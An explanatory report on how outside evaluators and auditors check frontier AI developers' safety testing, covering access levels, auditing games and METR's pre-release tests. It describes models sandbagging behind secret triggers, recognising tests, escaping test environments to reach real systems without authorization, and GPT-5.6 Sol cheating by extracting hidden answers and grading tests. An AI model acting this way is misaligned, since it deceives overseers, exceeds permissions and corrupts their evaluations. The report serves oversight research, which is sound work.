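# How Outsiders Can Check AI Developers' Safety Testing

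## What would it mean to check a developer's safety testing from outside?

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. They run safety tests to find out what harm a model could do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. The results help them decide whether to release a model, and with what restrictions. Much of this testing stays inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. Outside scrutiny means that people who do not work for the developer try to find out whether its testing deserves trust.

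### What developers test and what they publish

In most tests, evaluators give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyze its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some tests check for dangerous capabilities, for instance in hacking or biology. A model that shows these capabilities may still be fit for release if the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Developers therefore test the safeguards too. In red-teaming, testers try to get past them with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning.

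A model can also cause trouble when nobody is trying to misuse it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists the misconduct the company tests for: getting around an explicit denial of permission, hiding from the user an obstacle that stopped the work, taking destructive actions, and carrying out unauthorized requests from other AI agents. OpenAI uses fixed sets of test tasks, monitors its models as they do real work inside the company, and gives other AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves. The fixed tests cover failures that OpenAI already knows about, and the monitoring catches only what the monitors can detect.

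Some of this work is public. A safety framework is a company's statement of how it intends to assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Companies can rewrite their own frameworks. Anthropic replaced its framework with version 3.0 in February 2026 and had reached version 3.4 by July, so an outsider who wants to hold a company to its framework first has to establish which version applied.

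A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and their results. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic reported tests of the model's cybersecurity skill and conduct, and explained that it had decided not to offer the model to the general public because of a large jump in capability. A risk report is an assessment, argued from evidence, of the risk that a company's models pose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out numbered claims, including that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and has a section on what could make those claims wrong. A safety case is a more structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

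### One claim, taken apart

In this invented example, a company releases a model called Larch and states in the system card that Larch cannot help a novice make a pathogen. Larch would have to be weaker than the best real models, since Anthropic has judged that its Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The card includes two pieces of evidence. Larch answered 38% of 200 multiple-choice virology questions correctly, against 55% for virologists. And 20 people with no biology training, who spent two days writing a laboratory plan with Larch's help, did no better than 20 others who had only a search engine.

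An outsider can ask whether the testing was done as described. This includes whether the company tested the same version of the model that customers now use, whether it ran the questions once or ran them ten times and reported the lowest score, and whether the safeguards were switched on. If the safeguards were on and the company counted each refusal as a wrong answer, then 38% is a poor measure of how many questions Larch could answer without them. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) give a checklist of what a report on a chemical or biological test should state, including the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the number of runs. They note that some developers have reported results only for models with safeguards applied, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be once someone finds a way around the safeguards.

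Developers sometimes describe their own work incorrectly. The *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that Anthropic had trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. Within days, Anthropic issued a correction saying that the training data had also included the public test set. It replaced a chart of scores on that test set with scores on a semi-private set that it had not trained on. The benchmark has nothing to do with danger, and Anthropic published the correction itself, but a reader without access to the training records could not have checked which sets were used.

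Even if every statement in the Larch card is accurate, the testing may have been too weak to find the danger. With 20 people in each group, a standard statistical comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, and would probably miss a moderate one. Two days is also a short time to learn how to get good help from a model, and a determined novice would have months. Anthropic concedes the general point in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026): "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it".

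A further difficulty, with no close counterpart in testing a drug or a car, is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can change how the model behaves. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how Anthropic's risk report treats it as a reason for caution, because a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of its behaviour, Anthropic's method found that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction is not obvious, because OpenAI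 found that models that reason a lot about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. One would expect the opposite if models behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test kept some value.

A company can accurately report a strong test and still draw a conclusion that the test does not support. "Cannot help a novice make a pathogen" covers every novice, every pathogen and any amount of time, but the company measured multiple-choice answers and written plans. The Larch results would support a much narrower claim, that over two days the model gave untrained people no large advantage over a search engine in writing a plan. Batalis (2026), a biochemist, gives a real example in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, an essay on reading AI tests as experiments.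 Evidence that a model can spot errors that testers planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone rescue a failed experiment. The two abilities may overlap, but inferring one from the other needs its own support.

Outsiders also need to know what result would have changed the company's mind. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which scores would rule a dangerous capability in or out, and whether they set those conditions beforehand. Without that information, a company can interpret almost any score as reassuring. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 essay, complained that developers usually did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety, especially for biological threats. The blogger thezvi raised a similar concern in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreeing with Anthropic's November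 2026 decision that Mythos 5.2 stays below the company's second biology threshold, but asking what kind of higher score would have crossed it.

A clear and complete description of a safety test doesn't show that the test itself is good. McCaslin and colleagues say their checklist grades the reporting of an evaluation, not the evaluation itself. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for a common reporting format, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers treat complete paperwork as proof of rigorous testing.

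### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field often use "evaluation," "verification" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterizes a model, a system or the organization that runs it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a structured outside assessment that uses non-public information to verify a company's claims and judge its systems and practices against a standard.

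In the Larch case, a biologist who puts new virology questions to the model through its public interface is evaluating it. The biologist may learn something alarming, but won't have verified any claim in the system card. Someone who obtains the test logs and confirms the 38% has verified a claim, but still doesn't know whether the questions were any good. An auditor would verify claims and also examine how the company chose the test, who approved the release and whether the company followed its own framework. The auditor would then state how much confidence the findings deserve, for which Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

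### Why the developer's word, or its publications, will not do

The obvious reason for outside checks is that a developer has a financial interest in the result. A frontier developer judges whether its own product is too risky to sell while also trying to move fast and hold its place in the market. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars, and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) adds that tobacco companies concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years. These cases from other industries show that companies with a similar incentive and private control of the data have sometimes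 deceived the public for a long time before anyone could prove it, though they don't show that an AI developer has faked a safety test.

An honest company can also miss things. Large language models can behave and be used in so many ways that Anderljung and colleagues think developers are unlikely to find all the important flaws, even if they earnestly try. A case from 2026 supports their view. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to review its own transcripts, where it found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes these incidents, which the company had missed until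 then. Developers now also hand part of the oversight, including safety evaluations, to AI systems. In an international statement of research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that human operators may struggle to understand and verify such oversight.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why developers cannot simply publish everything and let the public judge. Some of the relevant information would be useful to malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A full account of a pathogen test, for example, might be hazardous. The commercial reason is more convenient for the company, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason explains a given omission. When the nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received a version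 with five passages that the public version leaves out. Even if developers published everything, most readers would lack the training to judge a virology benchmark or an argument about hidden misalignment. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show sensitive details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report.

### Who does the checking, and what they need

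The field is small, with a few dozen organizations worldwide by one estimate quoted by NPR. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and SecureBio, which specializes in biology, test models and review developers' reports. Private firms sell testing to developers and sometimes publish their own tests. One such firm, Gray Swan (2026), launched a public tracker of AI hazards on December 1, which it says it funds itself. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer's premises and systems for a period, which METR first piloted in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Government bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. Regulators and legislators can make scrutiny compulsory, as Illinois has done by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Academics and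 independent researchers look for flaws in released products, but *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) found that many never report what they discover because they lack legal protection and have nowhere to send it. Journalists can also publish information that employees have and outsiders can't see.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cautions that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. Anderljung and colleagues raised the same worry in 2023, citing the energy company Enron, whose external auditors failed to report its fraud. They set out six requirements for effective scrutiny, called ASPIRE: access, searching attitude, proportionality, independence, resources and expertise.

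Outside evaluators first need access to the model, because they can do little without it. They need to query it many times, retrain it to see what it can be made to do, and try a version without safety training. They may also need access to its internal workings, earlier related models and information about its training data. For Larch, evaluators would put the 200 questions to a version that does not refuse them. Wider access also raises the risk that the model or the methods behind it leak, so the paper favours controlled access through a cloud interface.

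They use "a searching attitude" to mean that evaluators should look for problems rather than fill in a form. They think of evaluators more as scientists than as auditors, and they want legal protection for good-faith testing, rewards for exposing flaws, and rival teams testing the same model. Standard tests are easy to compare but also easy to game. Volkswagen's cars, for example, met emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Brundage and colleagues, writing just over two years later, do want a standard audit process, but they would let auditors choose their own measures and change the scope in response to what they find.

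Proportionality means that scrutiny should grow with the risk. Aviation regulators examine a new aircraft more closely than a change to an existing one, and a model that is more capable, more novel or more widely used should also be examined more closely. Nobody knows what a model can do before testing it, so one proposed approach is to start from a prediction based on earlier models and adjust as results come in.

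Outside evaluators can be independent only if the developer gives up some control over who they are, how they are paid, what they may ask, what methods they may use, what they get to see, and what happens to their findings. Control over any one of these may be enough to undermine their independence in the others. For example, a developer that decides who gets access can in effect veto the whole evaluation.

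Resources are money, computing power and above all time, and they are the area where practice has moved furthest from the paper's recommendation. The paper proposed at least six months of outside scrutiny for frontier models, noting that OpenAI's GPT-4 received six months of evaluation before release. NPR reports that in 2026 SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, one fewer than agreed, and cut back its assessment. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an assessment often needs 20 business days or more. Six months may no longer be realistic anyway, since Anthropic published the card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and was assessing Opus 4.6 by February.

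Expertise is hard to assemble because no single team can cover everything a general-purpose model might do, and only a few government bodies hold the relevant knowledge of biological weapons. The need for expertise also conflicts with the need for independence. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear systems and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the right skills will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

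Anderljung and colleagues did not expect this kind of scrutiny to find every important risk, and they warned that people might put too much faith in it. The scrutiny also has no effect unless it changes a decision. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to use them.

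## How much must an outside evaluator be able to see?

Access is the first of Anderljung and colleagues' six requirements, but researchers disagree about how much is enough. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that a rigorous audit requires more than black-box access, which lets evaluators send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. Later that year, Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, called black-box access the minimum that auditors need and added that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. Both can be right, because the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim being checked. An evaluator can show that a model is dangerous using only a chat window, but needs much more access to show that it is safe.

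### What each kind of access makes checkable

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can establish that it has a dangerous ability, or that its safeguards fail, because a single clear success is enough. Failed attempts prove much less, because an evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and the result depends on how skilfully they prompt the model, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. If the model is already on sale, refusals and query limits also restrict testing. A biologist with ordinary access to Larch, the invented model from the previous section, could refute the claim that it cannot help a novice make a pathogen, but could not confirm it.

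At the next level of access, an evaluator can see word probabilities. The software running a language model computes a probability for every possible next word, or part of a word, before picking one. Suppose Larch gives the right answer a probability of 38% on each of the 200 virology questions. The score from a single run of the test would then have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points, but an evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 38% directly. This makes a reported score easier to verify. The advantage shrinks when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning the model happened to write.

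A model's raw chain of thought, the unedited text it produces while reasoning, helps evaluators tell whether the model cannot do a task or is refusing or holding back. It sometimes also shows the model speculating that it is in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, an evaluator that specializes in AI deception, ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 model. When the researchers removed such speculation from the model's reasoning, the rate at which it acted covertly rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could read the reasoning but not edit it could not have run this experiment.

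To check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, evaluators need a version without safeguards: a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, with the input and output filters switched off. Comparing it with the released version shows how much of the safety comes from the safeguards. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples, can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not. This is especially relevant if customers can fine-tune the model, because they could bring out the same abilities.

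White-box access lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while turning an input into an output). Evaluators can train a probe, a small program that reads the activations and estimates, for example, whether the model is lying. They can also alter the activations and see what changes. Evaluators most need this access to check claims about concealment, such as a claim that the model isn't underperforming on purpose or that it has no backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input sets off. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, argues that white-box tests can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, though it concedes that both face significant challenges.

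An evaluator with access to the training data can check whether a developer filtered out pathogen research, or whether test questions got into the training set, as they did with Claude Opus 4.5. Charnock and colleagues describe several degrees of disclosure, from a list of excluded topics to controlled searches of the datasets themselves.

Even full access to the model does not reveal how the company tested it or why managers approved its release. Evaluators need access to documents and staff to learn that. The most limited form of this access is a yes-or-no attestation from the company. OpenAI, for instance, once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results, which helps only a reader who already trusts OpenAI. Full test transcripts would show whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test, and interviews can reveal whether employees follow the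 written policy. Some risks also depend on how a developer uses its models internally, which is why *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving evaluators employee-like access.

Charnock and colleagues group all this into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is "grey-box" access, which adds fine-tuning and a partial view of the internals, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They want to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for but does not define. In their view, AL1 might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability might require AL3. Terms such as "black-box" are not yet standard. Charnock and colleagues count the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure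 Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, count it as grey-box access. Evaluators who are promised "black-box access" therefore may or may not see the model's reasoning.

### Two auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites a 2025 game by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues in which the flaw was a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, but a team that could only use the model through the developer's online interface (API access) did not. This is direct evidence that access can determine whether an audit succeeds. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, we can't tell which of them made the difference.

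A later game went worse for the auditors. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could spot sandbagging, when a model conceals what it can do. A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, performed below their real ability on some tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were benign, though some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditing team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and probe the models' activations. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was at least 90% confident that each benign model was sandbagging, and it recommended deploying only Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models.

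The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its hidden performance, which exposed it. The team still finished with only two of five right, partly because it withdrew its correct suspicion of Oak. It had run out of time to try the same training on the task where Oak was cheating, and later analysis suggested this would probably have worked. Probes had correctly indicated sandbagging in the first phase, but they also raised false alarms over the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them.

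The game involved only one auditing team and five models, too few to establish a general success rate. The red team also trained the concealment into the models directly, which may make it harder to detect than concealment that arises by accident. Still, the auditors had the weights of all five models throughout and mostly got the answer wrong, because they lacked time and trustworthy methods.

### When data and computing power can replace access

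Goyal and colleagues took up this problem in November 2026. They argue that the dispute over access has neglected two other things an auditor needs, data and computing power, and they propose a way to measure how far each can stand in for the others. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose what the audit should find out, such as how differently a model treats two groups.
2. Choose a measure of how well the auditor does, such as the average error of the estimate.
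3. Design a probe that takes whatever the auditor can see and returns an answer.
4. List the auditor's resources and the amounts of each to try.
5. Train and score a probe for every combination of those amounts.
6. Repeat this with different probe designs, keeping the best score for each combination.
7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations that achieve the same score.

A level curve connects combinations of access and query count that give the same audit score. If one curve includes both deep access with few queries and shallow access with many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other without lowering the score, and the two are "fungible". If the curve runs parallel to the access axis, more access doesn't improve the audit. Each score is a lower bound on what an auditor with those resources could achieve, because someone might invent a better probe.

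The researchers applied the framework to three tasks. The lowest level of access included only the model's final answer. Higher levels added its probabilities or raw score, then its hidden layers (the successive stages of activations inside the network), working back from the output towards the input. The researchers measured data by the number of queries or transcripts, and computing power by the number of parameters in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times.

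The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the probes between 4 and 100 queries. Larger probes cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. With at least 10,000 parameters in the probe, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them to estimate two averages.

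Final answers alone, by contrast, were not enough to detect manipulation. In this test, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to be similar to the real one but to produce the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probes had to identify such responses from 1,500 small classifiers. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the final answer stayed at about 0.50 however much data or computing power they had. Averaged over the different budgets, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. More data helped up to about 100 queries per model, but larger probes rarely helped.

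The third task used four openly available language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and a set of transcripts in which the models either told the truth or lied on instruction. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without hidden layers but only 0.06 with them. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90, almost as high as the 0.92 of an auditor with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Reaching 0.98 took both the extra transcripts and hidden-layer access. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 when transcripts were plentiful.

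The benefit of full access also varied by model. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma. Full access raised the score by 0.21 on Mistral's model and 0.08 on Gemma. On Mistral's model, unlike the others, more data could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. A regulator who based an access rule on Gemma's results would underestimate how much access an auditor of Mistral's model needs.

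The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user states a harmful purpose. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the familiar kind and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, where a model gives a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, the probes for two of the models were close to guessing. More data tended to make results on new kinds slightly worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data. Larger probes improved results by 0.03 on average.

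These results apply only partly to frontier models. The classifiers in the first two tasks have five inputs and, going by their layer sizes, fewer than 900 parameters each. They help show why a fairness audit and a manipulation audit need different things, but their results can't be extrapolated to a model many millions of times larger. The lie-detection task is closer to the real problem, but the researchers knew which replies were lies because they had the instructions, and an auditor of a frontier model has no such answer key. The fall from 0.99 to 0.67 shows what can happen when the real lies differ from the practice ones. The experiments also leave out several kinds of access that matter for dangerous capabilities, including fine-tuning, training data and internal documents. "Computing power" in the study means the size of a small probe, which costs very little compared with running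 a frontier model through long tests.

Goyal and colleagues' practical advice holds despite these limits. They want rules to specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit, which would give a company and an auditor something to negotiate over when the company won't open up its model. The rates at which these can substitute for one another would have to be measured again on the models being audited.

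### The case for white-box access and the developers' objections

Apollo Research thinks that evaluators can compromise little on access for one class of risk. If a model can deceive and can recognise a test, its good behaviour in a black-box test is weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Reading the chain of thought catches only the suspicions the model writes down. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found unstated awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness stated in the reasoning. Anthropic also suppressed the internal signals linked to this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misconduct. Outsiders without similar access have to rely on Anthropic's account of these results.

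Apollo Research therefore asks for access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools and intermediate activations. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests if the company's own testers can. More generally, it wants outsiders to have as much access as internal teams unless the company can show that they don't need it. Apollo has an interest in getting this access because it evaluates models for a living. But its argument that black-box tests are losing value is strong, and most of the evidence for it comes from the developers. Its confidence in activations is less well supported, given the false alarms in the sandbagging game and the poor results on unfamiliar lies. Activations give an evaluator more information, but someone still has to show that a given probe works on the model being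 tested.

Developers have several reasons for refusing access. The weights, training methods and data are trade secrets, and data or logs may contain personal information. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its safeguards. A competitor can copy a model without its weights by training another model on large numbers of its answers, which is called distillation. Even word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them.

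Hurel and colleagues, whose report Google supported, collect real cases of these dangers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through automated queries. US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. In 2023, Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

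Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are not specific to third-party evaluation, which weakens the objection. The alleged copying by DeepSeek went through an interface that OpenAI sells to the public, and the Google case involved an insider. Only the LLaMA leak followed from giving outside researchers access, and Meta had distributed the complete model, which evaluators seldom need. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let evaluators read activations or fine-tune through a controlled interface, with accounts that expire and a record of everything they do. Secure enclaves, which keep data encrypted while approved code runs on it, may eventually offer stronger protection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure arrangements that are possible and those companies have put in place.

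The public can also learn an evaluator's conclusion without seeing the evidence. Apollo Research proposes that an independent party review sensitive material from training and publish only its conclusion. The public would then have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the reviewer is competent and independent.

### AI Assurance Levels

Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what an evaluator can see. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence a whole audit deserves, based on time and scope as well as access.

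| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What they might conclude | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with reasoning, word probabilities and removable safeguards; a few internal documents | "We found no evidence of this ability in three weeks of tests" | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; sample logs, some training data, records of computing use and decisions; staff in several departments | The company's test results are reproducible and it followed its release rules | $1 million or more |
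| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, checks on the chips and unannounced inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

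At AAL-1, auditors largely take the company's word for anything they can't test through the interface, so they would miss deliberate concealment. AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They would rerun some of Larch's tests and check that customers are using the version it tested, which could expose careless work or selective reporting. They still assume that the samples they see are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment, though not a very sophisticated fraud that corrupts the monitoring itself. AAL-4 is for parties that assume bad faith, as in an agreement between the United States and China.

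The scope of an audit widens along with the access because accurate findings about one model may not hold for the whole company. A developer may have a well-protected public product but also an internal model with broader permissions and weaker controls. A new tool or a change to a filter can also make last month's finding out of date. An AAL-1 audit of a single system would reveal little about either problem.

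In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They wanted every frontier developer to meet at least that level and the leading companies to move up to AAL-2 soon, which they thought feasible by the middle of the year. They judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at that point, but thought that if large investments began soon, AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

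Practice has since advanced unevenly. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), written for its funders, says that the breadth of analysis and depth of access in its Frontier Risk Report let METR state a limit on risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. Work inside companies, with access to staff and internal documents, has some of the features of AAL-2. But SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's Astra model did not last even the few weeks that Brundage and colleagues consider typical of AAL-1.

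## What do independent tests before release show that the developer's own do not?

SecureBio spent four days testing OpenAI's Astra, a hurried version of the pre-release testing that developers and outside evaluators have used since GPT-4. Such testing has so far been most useful for finding weaknesses in safeguards and bad behaviour that the developer's own tests had not established. Outside evaluators have mostly agreed with the developer about whether a model is too capable to release, sometimes by relying on the developer's figures.

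### How a test runs

The developer and the outside testers first sign a contract. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes OpenAI's agreements with testers, which require them to keep the company's information secret and get written approval before publishing anything about an unreleased model. The model's outputs also count as confidential, so a tester can't post a transcript of it explaining how to culture a pathogen without approval. Once the model is on sale, testers can repeat the test on the public version and publish the result without approval. OpenAI offers every tester money or free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some testers decline the money. METR, a nonprofit, accepts no payment for its tests but does use free access from developers, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

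The developer then supplies a model, often an early checkpoint, which is a copy saved before training or tuning has finished. Testers can start sooner this way, but the model they test may differ from the one customers get. For tests in biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI has supplied versions with and without safeguards, and it has let some testers read the model's raw chain of thought. Developers may also agree not to store the testers' queries, so that they don't end up with copies of the test questions.

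Developers vary widely in how long they give outside testers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected figures for the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, largely from the companies' answers to a survey. xAI reported the longest continuous access for an outside tester, at more than five weeks. Google DeepMind reported three to five weeks and OpenAI two to three. OpenAI and xAI had let testers use a model without safety training or filters, while Google DeepMind had only switched off the filters. The index found no mention of outside testing at Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. xAI's long access is not much use to the public on its own, because xAI did not name its testers and nobody can ask them what they found.

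Testers use their own methods, such as running a set of tasks many times, letting the model work as an agent with software tools, or trying to break its safeguards. Sometimes they review the developer's experiment instead. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing testers its methods and results. It changed the final retraining process on their advice and published its reasons for rejecting other suggestions.

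The developer reads the evaluator's draft before publication. A summary usually goes into the system card, where OpenAI has the final say over the text. The evaluator may also publish a separate report. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the public version left out, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI. Sato said the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to trust him on that, but they can see from his list what was removed.

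### METR on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2025, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but the measure stopped working seven months later.

For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model and its raw chain of thought, and answered a questionnaire. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated the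 runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

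METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it is not much of an independent check on OpenAI because it relies partly on scores that OpenAI supplied.

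METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the model's cheating and concealment, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. But METR also warned that a future model with fewer visible faults might have learned to hide its faults. Testing through an online interface can't distinguish this from a real improvement in behavior.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. The post describes no change to the model as a result of the test.

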